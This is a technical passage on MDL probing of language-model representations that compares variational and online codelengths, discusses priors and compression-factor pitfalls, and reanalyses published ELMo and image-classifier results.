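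The direction of the divergence matters when estimating the size of the gap. Consider a probe with one layer of 1,000 hidden units. Rearranging the units, along with their weights, leaves its predictions unchanged, so under a prior that treats all units alike, the posterior covers 1,000! equivalent arrangements. Training usually fits β to only one of them. If the arrangements are well separated, the variational code is then longer than the Bayesian code by at least log₂(1,000!), or about 8,500 bits. This is modest for a large dataset, and the difference is smaller if the probe uses only a few of its units. The reversed divergence would be far larger, because β gives almost no probability to the other arrangements.

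### Training a variational probe

Voita and Titov built their variational probes by replacing the ordinary layers of the MLP with layers from a method that Louizos, Ullrich and Welling developed for shrinking neural networks (*Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, 2017). Such a probe has at least two trainable numbers, μ and σ, for every weight of an ordinary probe.

At each training step, the software draws a random number *e* from N(0, 1) for each weight and sets the weight to μ + σ*e*. It then computes the loss and adjusts μ and σ to reduce it. Blier and Ollivier used one such draw per step. Louizos and colleagues reduced the randomness in the updates by drawing each layer's outputs instead of its weights. If a unit's inputs are *x*ⱼ and its weights are independent normal variables, its output before the nonlinearity is also normal, with mean Σ *x*ⱼμⱼ and variance Σ *x*ⱼ²σⱼ², so the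 software can draw it directly.

In the example code for Ullrich and Louizos (2017), *Tutorial BayesianCompressionForDL*, the loss is the average cross-entropy per label plus KL/N, where N is the number of training examples. Both terms are in nats. Multiplying the loss by N and dividing by ln 2 gives the codelength in bits. Suppose that a probe trained on the 950,028 tags of the Penn Treebank has an average cross-entropy of 0.03 nats and a KL divergence of 30,000 nats. The loss is 0.03 + 0.0316 = 0.0616, and the codelength is about 84,400 bits.

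The example code sets N to 60,000, the number of training images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Someone who kept that value for the Penn Treebank would give the divergence nearly 16 times its proper weight during training. The resulting code would still be valid if they later computed its length correctly, since the formula holds for any β, but it would be longer than necessary.

When training ends, the researcher adds the divergence to the expected loss on the training labels, again computed with random weights. It is easy to leave out the randomness by mistake. For example, the layers in Ullrich and Louizos's *BayesianLayers.py* (2017) stop adding noise when the software is in evaluation mode. The loss then comes from the mean weights, which usually predict the labels better than random draws do. For a linear probe, the loss from the mean weights is never higher than the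 average loss over random draws. Adding this loss to the divergence understates the codelength, because the divergence is the codelength of imprecise weights, but the loss was computed with precise ones.

The data part is computed on the same labels that the probe trained on. This is valid because the model part counts the bits needed to describe whatever the weights have absorbed from those labels. It would be a mistake in the online code, where each probe has to predict new labels. Blier and Ollivier show the effect on MNIST with a network of three hidden layers of 200 units. Ordinary training lets the network memorise random labels for the images. When they trained it with the variational loss instead, the codelength for random labels settled at that of the uniform code, and the model part fell to zero. Each image had its own random label, so memorising a label would have added as many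 bits to the model part as it removed from the data part. With the true labels, the codelength was shorter than the uniform code's, and the model part made up about half of it. On a control task, memorising can still shorten the codelength, because each word's tag recurs.

Voita and Titov trained their variational probes for 200 epochs on the part-of-speech data. They kept the learning rate constant, whereas they lowered ("annealed") it for standard probes. Long training allows the method to remove unneeded parts of the probe. This probably takes time because the model part of the codelength starts out so large. In Ullrich and Louizos's layers, each weight begins with a standard deviation of about 0.011, which adds 5.8 bits to the codelength. For an MLP as large as Voita and Titov's, the model part would begin at about 12 million bits, whereas their final codelength at ELMo's first contextual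 layer was 85 kbits.

Louizos and colleagues used annealing differently in one of their experiments, gradually raising the weight of the divergence over the first 100 epochs so that the network could learn something before the penalty pushed it to simplify. The code is still valid as long as the final codelength includes the divergence at full weight. Because Voita and Titov train for a fixed 200 epochs, Bob also needs no development set.

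### Priors that make unused neurons cheap

A codelength of 85 kbits is very short for a probe with 2.07 million weights. Even if the labels took no bits to encode, the weights could average only 0.04 bits each, so nearly all of them must take almost none.

Under the prior N(0, 1), a weight adds nothing to the codelength if its distribution equals the prior, but it then varies with a standard deviation of 1 and adds noise to the probe's predictions. Alice can keep the weight close to 0 by giving it a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.01, but this adds 5.9 bits. Blier and Ollivier used a narrower prior, with a standard deviation of 0.05, because it gave the shortest codelengths. Under this prior, keeping the weight close to 0 adds only 1.6 bits, but a weight with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.01 adds 290 bits, compared with 6.6 under N(0, 1).

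Louizos and colleagues avoid this dilemma by making the width of the prior variable. They give each input of a layer a scale *z* and write every weight attached to that input as *z* times a number with the prior N(0, 1). If *z* is close to zero, so are all those weights. An input may be one element of the representation or one hidden unit, so the method can switch off whole neurons instead of scattered weights. Voita describes the intuition that a small probe is easy to communicate because only a few of its parameters need high precision.

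"Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning" proposes two priors for the scale. The first is log-uniform, with a density proportional to 1/|*z*|, so every order of magnitude is equally likely. It gives the normal-Jeffreys prior on the weights. The second is half-Cauchy, which gives the horseshoe prior. Both favour weights near zero but allow some to be large. The log-uniform prior tends either to remove a weight or to barely shrink it, while the horseshoe also gives substantial probability to intermediate amounts of shrinkage.

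Under the log-uniform prior, the number of bits needed to encode a scale depends only on the ratio of its standard deviation to its mean. In the approximation that Louizos and colleagues use, a scale takes 4.2 bits if its standard deviation is a tenth of its mean and 0.6 bits if the two are equal. The number of bits approaches zero as the ratio grows. Training can therefore shrink the mean and the standard deviation together until the neuron has no influence, without increasing the scale's codelength. The numbers that *z* multiplies can then return to their N(0, 1) prior, where they take no bits.

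After training, a researcher can delete the neurons whose ratio exceeds a threshold and inspect the smaller probe. Louizos and colleagues say that a researcher can set the threshold by eye, because the ratios usually form two well-separated clusters. Deleting neurons doesn't affect the codelength, which depends only on β, the prior and the labels.

Voita and Titov say they used Louizos and colleagues' layers with sparsity-inducing priors, but they do not say which of the two priors they used. It was probably the log-uniform prior, because Ullrich and Louizos released layers only for that one.

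### A prior that does not sum to one

The choice matters because the log-uniform prior is improper, meaning that it isn't a probability distribution. The area under 1/|*z*| is infinite, both near zero and in the tails, so no constant C makes C/|*z*| integrate to 1. The divergence contains the term −log₂ C, so halving C adds one bit for every scale, and nothing in the prior determines C. The formula therefore fixes the divergence only up to a constant, and the approximation sets this constant so that the divergence is zero bits for a neuron dominated by noise.

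An additive constant has no effect on training, but it does change the reported number of bits. Voita and Titov's MLP has 1,024 + 1,000 + 1,000 = 3,024 inputs across its three layers, so it would have 3,024 scales. One way to obtain a proper prior is to cut off the log-uniform distribution at the smallest and largest normal numbers that a 32-bit format can hold, about 10⁻³⁸ and 3 × 10³⁸. If β is confined to the same range, each scale then needs 5.5 bits more than the approximation gives, or about 16 kbits in total. At ELMo's first contextual layer, the codelength would rise by almost a fifth, from 85 to about 101 kbits, with the same β. With the range of a 16-bit format, it would rise by only 7 kbits. Neither range is the correct one, and a prior better suited to sparse probes might add fewer bits.

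Adding the same constant to every layer's codelength doesn't change the differences between layers or between real and control tags, as long as the probe starts with the same number of neurons. It does change the ratios of codelengths. It also changes comparisons between probes of different widths, because a wider probe has more scales.

Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani raise a deeper objection to the log-uniform prior in *Variational Bayesian dropout* (2018), which expands on *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (2017). They prove that the prior generally makes the posterior improper as well. The prior has infinite mass around zero, and a network with one weight set to zero still gives the labels some positive probability. The product of the prior and the likelihood therefore has infinite mass, so the posterior cannot integrate to 1. Their proof concerns priors on individual weights,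 but the same reasoning applies to a scale that several weights share. The exact Bayesian codelength then doesn't exist, so the variational codelength can't be an upper bound on it. Hron and colleagues conclude that the standard arguments from Bayesian inference and minimum description length cannot explain why the method produces sparse networks.

They also argue that cutting off the prior is not a harmless fix. In a logistic regression with one weight and one observation, the posterior mean approached zero, a positive number of their choosing, or infinity, depending on how they moved the two ends of the prior's range outward. Any particular range is therefore a substantive assumption that needs justification.

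They suggest treating the objective as penalised maximum likelihood, in which the divergence is a penalty that discourages complicated networks. The method may still work well in practice on this reading, but they note that one could then multiply the penalty by any positive number, so it would not be a count of bits.

The improper prior is less of a problem for codelengths than this suggests. The bits-back procedure needs a proper prior that Alice and Bob choose before seeing the labels, and a β that Bob can reproduce, but it never uses the posterior. A log-uniform prior with a cut-off meets these conditions, and its codelength is valid even if the posterior behaves strangely as the range grows. Doubling the range on a logarithmic scale adds one bit per scale. The improper prior therefore affects the absolute codelength more than the comparison between two layers.

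A reply, *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior* (2018), agrees with the objection that the log-uniform prior makes the divergence infinite. This is the limit of the cut-off version, in which the number of bits for each scale grows without bound as the range widens. The reply proposes a two-level prior, for which the divergence is finite and computable. That divergence is conditional on a further parameter γ, so if training sets γ from the labels, a codelength would also have to include the bits needed to send γ. The horseshoe prior is another proper alternative, and Louizos and colleagues worked out its divergence in 2017, but Ullrich and Louizos's release doesn't include the layers for it, so anyone who wants to use it for probing has to write them or find them elsewhere.

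## What does compression relative to a uniform code mean?

A codelength of 96 kbits is hard to judge without knowing the number of labels and classes. Researchers therefore compare it with the length of the uniform code, which is *n* log₂ K bits for *n* labels from K classes. They report either the ratio of the uniform codelength to the probe's codelength or the inverse of that ratio.

### Compression ratio and compression factor

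Blier and Ollivier compute the compression ratio by dividing the codelength by the codelength under a uniform code, so a smaller ratio means better compression. With the uniform code, the 60,000 training labels of MNIST take 60,000 × log₂ 10, or about 199,300 bits. Their best online code took 4,100 bits, which gives a ratio of about 0.02.

Voita and Titov divide the uniform codelength by the probe's codelength. They call this compression factor "compression", and larger values are better. For the real part-of-speech tags at ELMo's first contextual layer, they report a factor of 53.06, which would be 0.019 as a ratio. Blier and Ollivier's MNIST result, converted from a ratio to a factor, would be about 49.

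The compression of 53.06 again fits a kbit of 1,024 bits. The uniform code's 5,217,400 bits are 5,095 such kbits, and dividing by the codelength of 96 kbits gives 53.07, which matches the published value up to the rounding of 96. Blier and Ollivier give the uniform codelength for MNIST as 199 kbits, so their kbit is 1,000 bits.

Mixing up the two conventions is a bigger danger. In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) probed BERT and similar language models for the gender of the person described in a short biography. They define compression as the online codelength divided by the uniform cost, but they report 23.08 for the last layer of BERT-large and interpret higher values as more gender information. By their formula, 23.08 would mean that the probe needed 23 times as many bits as the uniform code. Their interpretation makes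 sense only if the values are factors, meaning the uniform cost divided by the online codelength.

### Values above, at and below 1

A compression factor of 1 means Alice needs as many bits with the probe as with the uniform code. A factor of 2 means she needs half as many, and a factor below 1 means she needs more.

A probe's codelength can exceed that of the uniform code, which puts the compression factor below 1. If a probe gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.25, that label takes 2 bits instead of 1. Blier and Ollivier's large image network overfitted the early blocks, and its total codelength fell below that of the uniform code only after 5,000 CIFAR10 labels, although it was already using fewer bits per new label after 1,000. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) states that the factor is always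 at least 1, and *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (2021) calls the uniform codelength the maximum possible, but neither claim holds in general.

Alice could guard against this by computing both codelengths and using one bit to tell Bob which code she chose. Researchers usually report the probe's codelength without this step, so compression factors below 1 can occur. A factor below 1 means that the code is inefficient, but the representation may still contain information about the labels.

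Differences between factors are easy to misjudge because the factor is inversely proportional to the codelength. With two classes, going from a factor of 1 to 2 saves half a bit per label, while going from 23 to 24 saves 0.002 bits. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar count a layer as biased if its factor exceeds that of a randomly initialised network by more than a fixed threshold, so the same threshold can represent very different numbers of bits. In BERT-base, a debiasing method that uses extra dropout raised the factor from 23.47 to 24.63, which they describe as a failure to suppress bias. The change is 0.002 bits per biography, small enough that one would want to see it repeated over several seeds.

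Averaging compression factors across seeds has the same problem. Suppose the uniform code takes 1,000 bits and two seeds give codelengths of 50 and 100 bits. The factors are 20 and 10, which average to 15, but the average codelength of 75 bits corresponds to a factor of 13.3. It is safer to average the codelengths first, then divide the uniform codelength by that average.

### Compression without a representation

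The uniform code takes no account of how often each class occurs. Suppose that 90% of the labels in a binary task are "no" and 10% are "yes". A code that uses only these proportions needs 0.152 bits for each "no" and 3.322 bits for each "yes", for an average of

0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits per label.

A code based only on the class frequencies uses an average of H(Y) = −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ bits per label, where *p*ₖ is the share of class *k*. This is the entropy of the labels. For two classes split 90/10, it is 0.469 bits, while the uniform code needs 1 bit, so the compression factor is 1/0.469 = 2.13 without any use of the representation. An ordinary probe can approach this factor even if the representation is pure noise, because it normally includes a constant for each class that it can fit to the class frequencies.

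Bob does not know the frequencies in advance, but on a large dataset, sending them adds little to the codelength. On the Penn Treebank, Alice can send 44 counts at 20 bits each, and Bob can work out the remaining count from the total. These 880 bits are less than 1% of the online codelength at the first contextual layer.

On small datasets, encoding the frequencies takes relatively many bits. *Revisiting enumerative two-part crude MDL for Bernoulli and multinomial distributions (Extended version)* (2016) studies a code for binary strings that first gives the number of ones and then identifies the string among those with that number. This code is shorter than the uniform code for only 11% of ten-digit strings and 3.5% of 100-digit strings. Most strings have roughly as many ones as zeros, so sending the count takes more bits than it saves.

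Label imbalance can reverse the meaning of a published compression factor. In *MultiContrievers*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) probed models that turn documents into vectors for search. In one of their datasets, BiasinBios, 55% of the biographies are of men, so the label entropy is 0.993 bits and the label frequencies alone give a factor of 1.01. In their Wikipedia dataset, 85% are of men, so the entropy is 0.610 bits and the frequencies alone give 1.64. After removing the directions from which a linear classifier could predict gender, they report a factor of 1.4, which they interpret as nearly no gender information, since 1 means no compression. On the Wikipedia data, a factor of 1.4 would be worse than ignoring the vectors. On BiasinBios, which they used for most of their analysis, it would mean 0.714 bits per label, or 28% below the label entropy, so the vectors would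 hold much less gender information than before the removal, but more than "nearly none".

The number of classes can distort the factor too. The Wikipedia dataset originally had a third gender label on about 180 of 6 million examples. Including that label would raise the uniform cost from 1 bit to log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits per label, while the label entropy would grow by only about 0.0005 bits. If the probe's codelength also stayed nearly the same, its factor would rise by almost 60%. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues left the label out for this reason.

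### How much the representation can contribute

A bound from information theory separates the two sources of compression. Suppose that the pairs of representations and labels are independent draws from one joint distribution. Whatever code Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, its expected length is at least H(Y|X) bits per label, the entropy that remains in the label once the representation is known. The expected saving over the uniform code is therefore at most log₂ K − H(Y|X) bits per label. Adding and subtracting H(Y) gives

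log₂ K − H(Y|X) = [log₂ K − H(Y)] + [H(Y) − H(Y|X)] = [log₂ K − H(Y)] + I(X;Y).

The first bracket is the number of bits saved by using the class frequencies instead of a uniform code. The second is the mutual information I(X;Y), the number of bits the representation provides about the label.

Blier and Ollivier derive the bound for savings relative to H(Y), then say that mutual information also limits the saving over the uniform code. This is correct for CIFAR10 because its ten classes are equally common, which makes the first bracket zero. It fails for the 90/10 labels, where a code can save 0.531 bits per label over the uniform code even if the representation is noise and the mutual information is zero.

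Suppose a probe on the 90/10 task has a codelength of 0.30 bits per label. Its compression factor is 3.33, and it saves 0.70 bits per label over the uniform code. The class frequencies account for 0.531 bits of that saving, which leaves 0.169 for the representation.

On average, that remainder cannot exceed the mutual information, but it can be much smaller because the codelength also includes the bits needed to learn the probe. Two representations that are functions of each other have the same mutual information with the labels, but their codelengths can differ widely if the probe learns the labels more easily from one than from the other. A compression factor therefore reflects both how much information the representation has about the labels and how easily the probe can use it.

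Voita and Titov mention the code based on class frequencies, but they calculate their compression factors only against the uniform code. A study should report both baselines, *n* log₂ K and *n*H(Y), along with the codelength in bits. Readers can then work out the share of the label entropy that the probe removed,

1 − L / (*n*H(Y)).

In the last example, the share is 1 − 0.30/0.469, or 36%. It is zero for a probe that does no better than the class frequencies and negative for one that does worse. *Theory as data compression* (2026) proposes a more general score, which compares codelength with a baseline model chosen by the researcher and an estimate of the conditional entropy. For a fixed dataset, baseline and estimate, the score falls linearly as codelength rises, so it ranks models in the same order as codelength does. Changing the baseline makes the number easier to interpret but doesn't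 change which layer scores best.

### Random labels and control tasks

If someone draws every label independently and uniformly from K classes, no code is likely to do much better than the uniform one. Blier and Ollivier prove this by counting. There are Kⁿ possible sequences of n labels, all equally likely. To save more than δ bits, Alice would need a program shorter than *n* log₂ K − δ bits that outputs the right sequence. Fewer than Kⁿ/2^δ programs are that short, and each outputs only one sequence, so the chance that any of them outputs the right one is below 2^−δ. Their statement allows one more bit for rounding.

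Alice can even choose the program after seeing the labels, since its length already accounts for everything Bob needs. The representations do not help either, because the labels were drawn independently of them.

The result depends on the labels being uniform. Random labels in 90/10 proportions can still be compressed by a factor of about 2.13, because a code can use their frequencies. The remaining *n*H(Y) bits cannot be compressed.

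Control tags can be compressed because every occurrence of a word gets the same tag. Suppose that a text has 1,000 word types, each of which occurs 20 times, and that each type gets a tag drawn uniformly from 45. The uniform code takes 20,000 × log₂ 45, or about 109,800 bits. If Bob can tell from the representations which words are the same, Alice needs to send each type's tag only once, which takes 1,000 × log₂ 45, or about 5,500 bits. The compression factor can therefore reach about 20, the average number of occurrences per word type, even though the tags are random.

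Voita and Titov measured online compression factors of 16.87, 9.89 and 7.11 for control tags at ELMo's layers 0, 1 and 2. They attribute the decline to the control task's dependence on recognising the word. A factor of 7 alone is therefore not evidence that a layer encodes a linguistic property.

Drawing the control tags in proportion to the real ones also doesn't guarantee that both sets of labels have the same entropy in running text. The single tag drawn for "the" applies to every "the", so one draw can noticeably shift the tag frequencies. It is best to calculate H(Y) separately for the real and control labels.

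### Which comparisons the factor supports

When the labels stay the same and only the representation changes, the uniform codelength is constant, so ranking representations by factor gives the same order as ranking them by codelength. Using 2,070,382 part-of-speech labels with 48 tags, Voita and Titov compared ELMo with a version in which random matrices replaced all the weights above the embedding layer. The online factor was 24.5 at the embedding layer, 38.5 at the first contextual layer of the random version and 58.8 at the same layer of the trained model. The untrained layer reached 38.5 by mixing in context at random, so a high factor doesn't by itself show that training helped.

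Comparing compression factors also requires equal numbers of labels. *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* uses the factor instead of the codelength to "eliminate the effect of N", the number of labels. But the factor removes only the growth in codelength that is proportional to N. It still tends to rise with more data because the bits needed for learning are spread over more labels. The online code's first block also limits how high the factor can go.

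Comparisons between tasks with different numbers of classes are much less informative. In the same experiments, the first contextual layer of the trained ELMo had a compression factor of 58.8 for parts of speech and 4.0 for coreference, a two-class task in which the probe decides whether two phrases refer to the same thing. Much of this 15-fold difference comes from the uniform code, which takes 5.58 bits per label for 48 tags and 1 bit for coreference. The codelengths themselves are 0.095 and 0.25 bits per label, which differ by a factor of 2.6. Even this smaller difference does not measure how well the layer encodes each property, because the tasks also differ in label entropy and in how much a probe has to learn.

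Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found a higher compression factor for gender, which has two classes, than for occupation, which has 28. They concluded that gender is easier to extract, and this conclusion also holds when codelength is measured in bits per label. The uniform code takes 1 bit per label for gender and 4.81 for occupation, so a higher factor for gender implies fewer bits per label. The size of the gap is less meaningful because it depends on the number of occupations in the dataset. They also found that the ratio of the gender factor to the occupation factor was lower in their search models than in the BERT models they had trained them from. This comparison is sound because the labels are the same for both kinds of model, so the uniform codelengths cancel.

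## Do the online and variational estimates agree?

On ELMo, the two codes usually rank layers and tasks in the same order. They disagree on several close comparisons, and their estimates of how much one representation improves on another sometimes differ widely. On image classifiers, the variational codelengths were two to six times as long as the online ones.

A variational codelength is short if a small probe is enough, and an online codelength is short if a probe learns from few labels. Since the two codes give similar results on ELMo, Voita and Titov argue that both must reflect the same property, the strength of the regularity that links the representations to the labels.

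### Image classifiers

Blier and Ollivier computed both codelengths for the labels of MNIST and CIFAR10. Their networks worked from the images themselves, not from another model's representations. Codelengths here are in units of 1,000 bits:

| Dataset | Uniform code | Variational code | Online code | Test accuracy, variational | Test accuracy, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 199 | 24.1 | 4.10 | 95.5% | 99.5% |
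| CIFAR10 | 166 | 89.0 | 45.3 | 61.6% | 93.3% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 22.2 kbits for the variational code on MNIST, which hardly changes the comparison with the online code. Blier and Ollivier were surprised that the variational code was longer, because variational training minimises the variational codelength directly, while the networks in the online code only learn to predict labels.

The comparison uses different networks for the two codes, because Blier and Ollivier reported whichever network they tried gave the shortest codelength for each code. For the online code, these were convolutional networks with 8 convolutional layers on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR10, and the CIFAR10 network also trained on altered copies of the images. The networks for the variational code were much smaller. The main text describes small convolutional networks, while the appendix reports that fully connected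 ones compressed better. Some of the gap in the table may therefore come from the networks and their training.

Blier and Ollivier suggest several explanations. One is a large divergence between the learned distribution β and the posterior, which makes the variational codelength longer than the Bayesian one. Training may not have found the best β, or even the best β may match the posterior poorly, because β treats the weights as independent normal variables and the posterior may have a very different form.

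Alternatively, the Bayesian codelength could be longer than the online one. A large model may predict badly when it has seen few labels, and the extra bits from those early predictions stay in the total. Blier and Ollivier left the question open, but they doubted that the prior was the cause, because normal priors of various widths and a related conjugate prior gave similar results.

### Part-of-speech tags and control tags

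Voita and Titov's experiment on the Penn Treebank is a fairer comparison. Both codes started from the same MLP and the same words, and each had to encode both the real tags and the random control tags. The codelengths, in kbits of 1,024 bits, were:

| ELMo layer | Real tags, variational | Real tags, online | Control tags, variational | Control tags, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embedding) | 163 | 173 | 267 | 302 |
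| 1 | 85 | 96 | 470 | 515 |
| 2 | 103 | 115 | 612 | 717 |

The two codes give the same order in every comparison. For real tags, layer 1 has the shortest codelength and the embedding layer (layer 0) has the longest. For control tags, the codelength grows from layer 0 to layer 2. Control tags take more bits than real tags at every layer, about 5.5 times as many at layer 1 under both codes. At the embedding layer the ratio is 1.6 or 1.7, depending on the code, which is less than the "at least twice" that Voita and Titov state.

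The online codelength is always longer than the variational one, by 6% to 17%. The order of the layers is better evidence of agreement than these similar totals, because the variational totals depend on the cut-off for the log-uniform prior that Voita and Titov probably used. A 32-bit cut-off would add 16 kbits, which is enough to make the variational code the longer one for real tags at every layer, but it would not change the order of the layers.

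In both the online and variational codes, the model part is several times larger for control tags than for real tags. The probes for control tags also stay larger after pruning. At layer 1, the pruned probe for real tags kept 664 of its 1,024 inputs, 55 of the 1,000 units in its first hidden layer and 35 of the 1,000 in its second, which leaves about 40,000 of the original 2.07 million weights. The probe for control tags kept 824 inputs and 272 and 260 hidden units, or about 307,000 weights. The control task, which took more labels to learn, also took more neurons, as Voita and Titov's interpretation predicts.

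### Trained and random ELMo

Random control tags are an easy test because they differ so much from real tags. Voita and Titov's other experiment involves finer distinctions. It compares trained ELMo with the version that has random weights above the embedding layer.

The experiments used seven tasks from an existing suite called edge probing, in which the probe receives only the vectors for one or two marked stretches of text. Depending on the task, it predicts a word's part of speech, the type of a phrase (a constituent), the grammatical dependency between two words, the kind of thing a name refers to (an entity), the role a phrase plays in relation to a verb, whether two phrases refer to the same thing (coreference), or the relation between two nouns. The probe condenses each stretch into a single vector and passes the result to a small MLP. The datasets range from 2,070,382 labels for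 parts of speech to 6,851 for relations between nouns.

Each cell below gives the variational codelength followed by the online one, in kbits:

| Task | Layer 0 | Layer 1, trained | Layer 1, random | Layer 2, trained | Layer 2, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 483 / 462 | 209 / 192 | 273 / 294 | 252 / 216 | 273 / 294 |
| Constituents | 1,181 / 1,149 | 603 / 570 | 877 / 1,081 | 719 / 680 | 875 / 1,074 |
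| Dependencies | 158 / 175 | 80 / 74 | 103 / 106 | 94 / 82 | 103 / 106 |
| Entities | 40 / 40 | 27 / 27 | 34 / 35 | 30 / 26 | 34 / 35 |
| Semantic roles | 411 / 381 | 228 / 212 | 306 / 365 | 272 / 245 | 306 / 363 |
| Coreference | 57.4 / 60 | 50.3 / 51 | 54.5 / 65 | 56.8 / 55 | 54.3 / 65 |
| Relations | 11.5 / 15.9 | 8.0 / 8.8 | 9.7 / 11.8 | 8.4 / 8.6 | 9.7 / 11.7 |

Most of the large differences appear under both codes. Every trained contextual layer has a shorter codelength than the embedding layer. Trained layers also have shorter codelengths than random ones in all 14 comparisons under the online code and in 13 of the 14 under the variational code.

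The two estimates agree less well on the order of the two trained layers. The variational codelengths are longer for layer 2 than for layer 1 on every task, but the online codelengths are slightly shorter for layer 2 on entities (26 against 27 kbits) and relations (8.6 against 8.8 kbits). Voita and Titov's statement that layer 2 is worse for all tasks is therefore true only under the variational code.

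Both online differences are tiny. For entities, the published compression factors are 19.9 and 19.8, which implies a gap of less than 0.3 kbits, or about 1%. Voita and Titov don't report how much the results vary between seeds for these tasks, so the online code may not separate the two layers. The variational code separates them by about 9% for entities. A researcher would therefore report a clear advantage for layer 1 using only the variational code, but a tie using only the online code.

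The two estimates conflict more seriously on coreference. At layer 2, the variational codelength is 56.8 kbits for trained ELMo and 54.3 for the random version, so training appears to have made the layer slightly worse. The online codelengths are 55 and 65, so the trained model is clearly better by that measure. The random layers also improve on the embedding layer under the variational code (about 54 kbits against 57.4) but not under the online code (65 against 60).

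The estimates may conflict at layer 2 because of differences in how well the probes learned the task, rather than in how bits are counted in each code. An ordinary probe reached 92.2% accuracy on the trained layer and 90.4% on the random one. The variational probe reached 90.3% and 90.5%, so it gained nothing from whatever advantage the trained layer offers.

### The size of a difference

Even when the two codes give the same order, they can differ greatly on the size of a difference. One purpose of this experiment was to find out how much of ELMo's advantage comes from training and how much from mixing in context, which random layers also do. For constituents, moving from the embedding layer to trained layer 1 shortens the codelength by about 580 kbits under either code. Moving to random layer 1 shortens it by 304 kbits under the variational code but only 68 under the online code. Random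 mixing thus achieves 53% of the trained model's reduction under the variational code and 12% under the online code. For semantic roles, the shares are 57% and 9%.

Voita and Titov conclude that, for all tasks, the gain from context is at least twice as large for the trained model as for the random one. For constituents and semantic roles, this holds only under the online code. For parts of speech, it holds under neither code, since the random model's gain is 77% of the trained model's under the variational code and 62% under the online code.

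Here too, the probes differed. On random layer 1, the ordinary probe labelled 77.6% of constituents correctly and the variational probe 81.4%, although on the trained layer the two were within half a point. The ordinary probes used dropout, which switches off some units at random during training, and stopped early. The variational probes used no dropout and trained for at least 200 epochs. Perhaps the ordinary probes had not finished learning from the random layers, in which case the online code makes those layers look worse than they are. Training the ordinary probes for longer and recomputing the online codelength would test this.

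The variational probes were not better in general. On relations, the task with the fewest labels, they were 4 to 8 points less accurate than the ordinary probes.

### Why the codes agree for simple models

The codes are closely related, although their procedures differ. As Grünwald explains, any probability distribution over a sequence of labels can be split into predictions of each label from the labels before it. The exact Bayesian code is therefore also an online code. It predicts each label with a mixture of all possible probes, weighted by the prior and by how well each probe has predicted the labels so far. The online code used in probing replaces this mixture with a single trained probe.

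For a probe with one parameter, the replacement can cost nothing. Consider again the ten labels of which eight are "noun", with a probe that ignores the representation. With a uniform prior, the Bayesian mixture gives the next label a probability of

(nouns so far + 1) / (labels so far + 2)

of being a noun. Suppose Alice and Bob adopt this rule as their training procedure and retrain after every label. The ten predictions multiply to 1/495 in whatever order the labels come, so the online codelength is 8.95 bits, exactly the Bayesian value. The best variational code in the earlier example took 9.20 bits.

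The result depends on the training procedure. Alice and Bob could instead set the probability of a noun to the share of nouns so far, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. But if the sequence began "noun, noun, other", they would give the third label a probability of zero, and encoding it would take infinitely many bits.

For models with more parameters, there is a standard approximation. Blier and Ollivier note that under strong assumptions, two-part codes, the Bayesian code and online codes based on maximum likelihood all have the codelength

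L = *n*H(Y|X) + (*d*/2) log₂ *n* + O(1),

where *d* is the number of parameters and O(1) is a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows. The first term is the unavoidable cost of the labels given the representations, and the second is the cost of learning the model.

The second term arises differently in each code. In a two-part code, *n* labels determine each parameter to within a range proportional to 1/√*n*, so it is worth sending only enough digits to reach that precision. This takes about log₂ √*n* = ½ log₂ *n* bits per parameter, or (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits for *d* parameters. In the online code, a model fitted to *i* labels has an average loss on the next label about *d*/(2*i*) nats higher than the true probabilities would give. Adding 1/*i* over all the labels gives approximately ln *n*, so the total excess is about (*d*/2) ln *n* nats, or (*d*/2) log₂ *n* bits, which matches the length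 of the parameters in the two-part code.

The assumptions are that different parameter values give different predictions, that the data come from some member of the model family, that the prior is suitable, and that the trained model uses all *d* parameters. Blier and Ollivier point out that deep networks usually satisfy none of these. For example, their hidden units are interchangeable, and dropout and early stopping replace maximum likelihood. The formula also doesn't cover the variational code, which can be longer than the Bayesian one.

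Even a linear probe has too many parameters for the formula to be accurate. With 1,024 inputs and 45 tags, it has 45,056 free weights, because only the differences between the tags' scores matter. For the Penn Treebank, (*d*/2) log₂ *n* is about 447,000 bits, more than four times the online codelength of Voita and Titov's much larger MLP on layer 1. Grünwald warns that a closely related expansion is generally valid only if there are far fewer parameters than data points. The formula therefore can't predict a probe's codelength, although it does explain why the codes could agree.

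### When no member of the model family is correct

The assumption that the data come from the model family matters most to the online code. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-Loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, studied what happens when it fails, for a class of one-parameter models that includes the Poisson distribution for counts. They measured redundancy, the expected number of extra nats compared with the best member of the family. For the online code with maximum likelihood, it grows as (*c*/2) ln *n*, where

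*c* = variance of the true distribution / variance of the closest distribution in the family.

Bayesian and two-part codes have 1 in place of *c*. If the family contains the true distribution, the two variances are equal and all the codes grow at the same rate.

A Poisson distribution's variance equals its mean. Suppose someone fits one to 10,000 counts with a mean of 4 and a variance of 8. The closest Poisson distribution also has a mean of 4, so its variance is 4 and *c* = 2. The growth term is 6.6 bits for the Bayesian code and 13.3 bits for the online code. If the true variance is 2 instead, *c* is 0.5 and the online code's term is 3.3 bits. The online code can therefore be longer or shorter than the Bayesian one.

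This variation may be harmless or even useful for compressing data. It is less desirable when codelengths are used to choose between models, which is close to what probing does when it ranks layers. Grünwald and de Rooij say their results suggest, but do not prove, that online maximum-likelihood codes are typically worse than Bayesian codes, and never better, for choosing between two non-overlapping models.

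Their theorem doesn't cover neural probes, which have many parameters, take inputs and are rarely trained to maximum likelihood. But it shows that the two estimates could disagree even with perfect optimisation. A linear probe is the wrong model if it can't represent the true relation between vectors and labels, and it may be more wrong for one layer than for another.

### Small probes and deep networks

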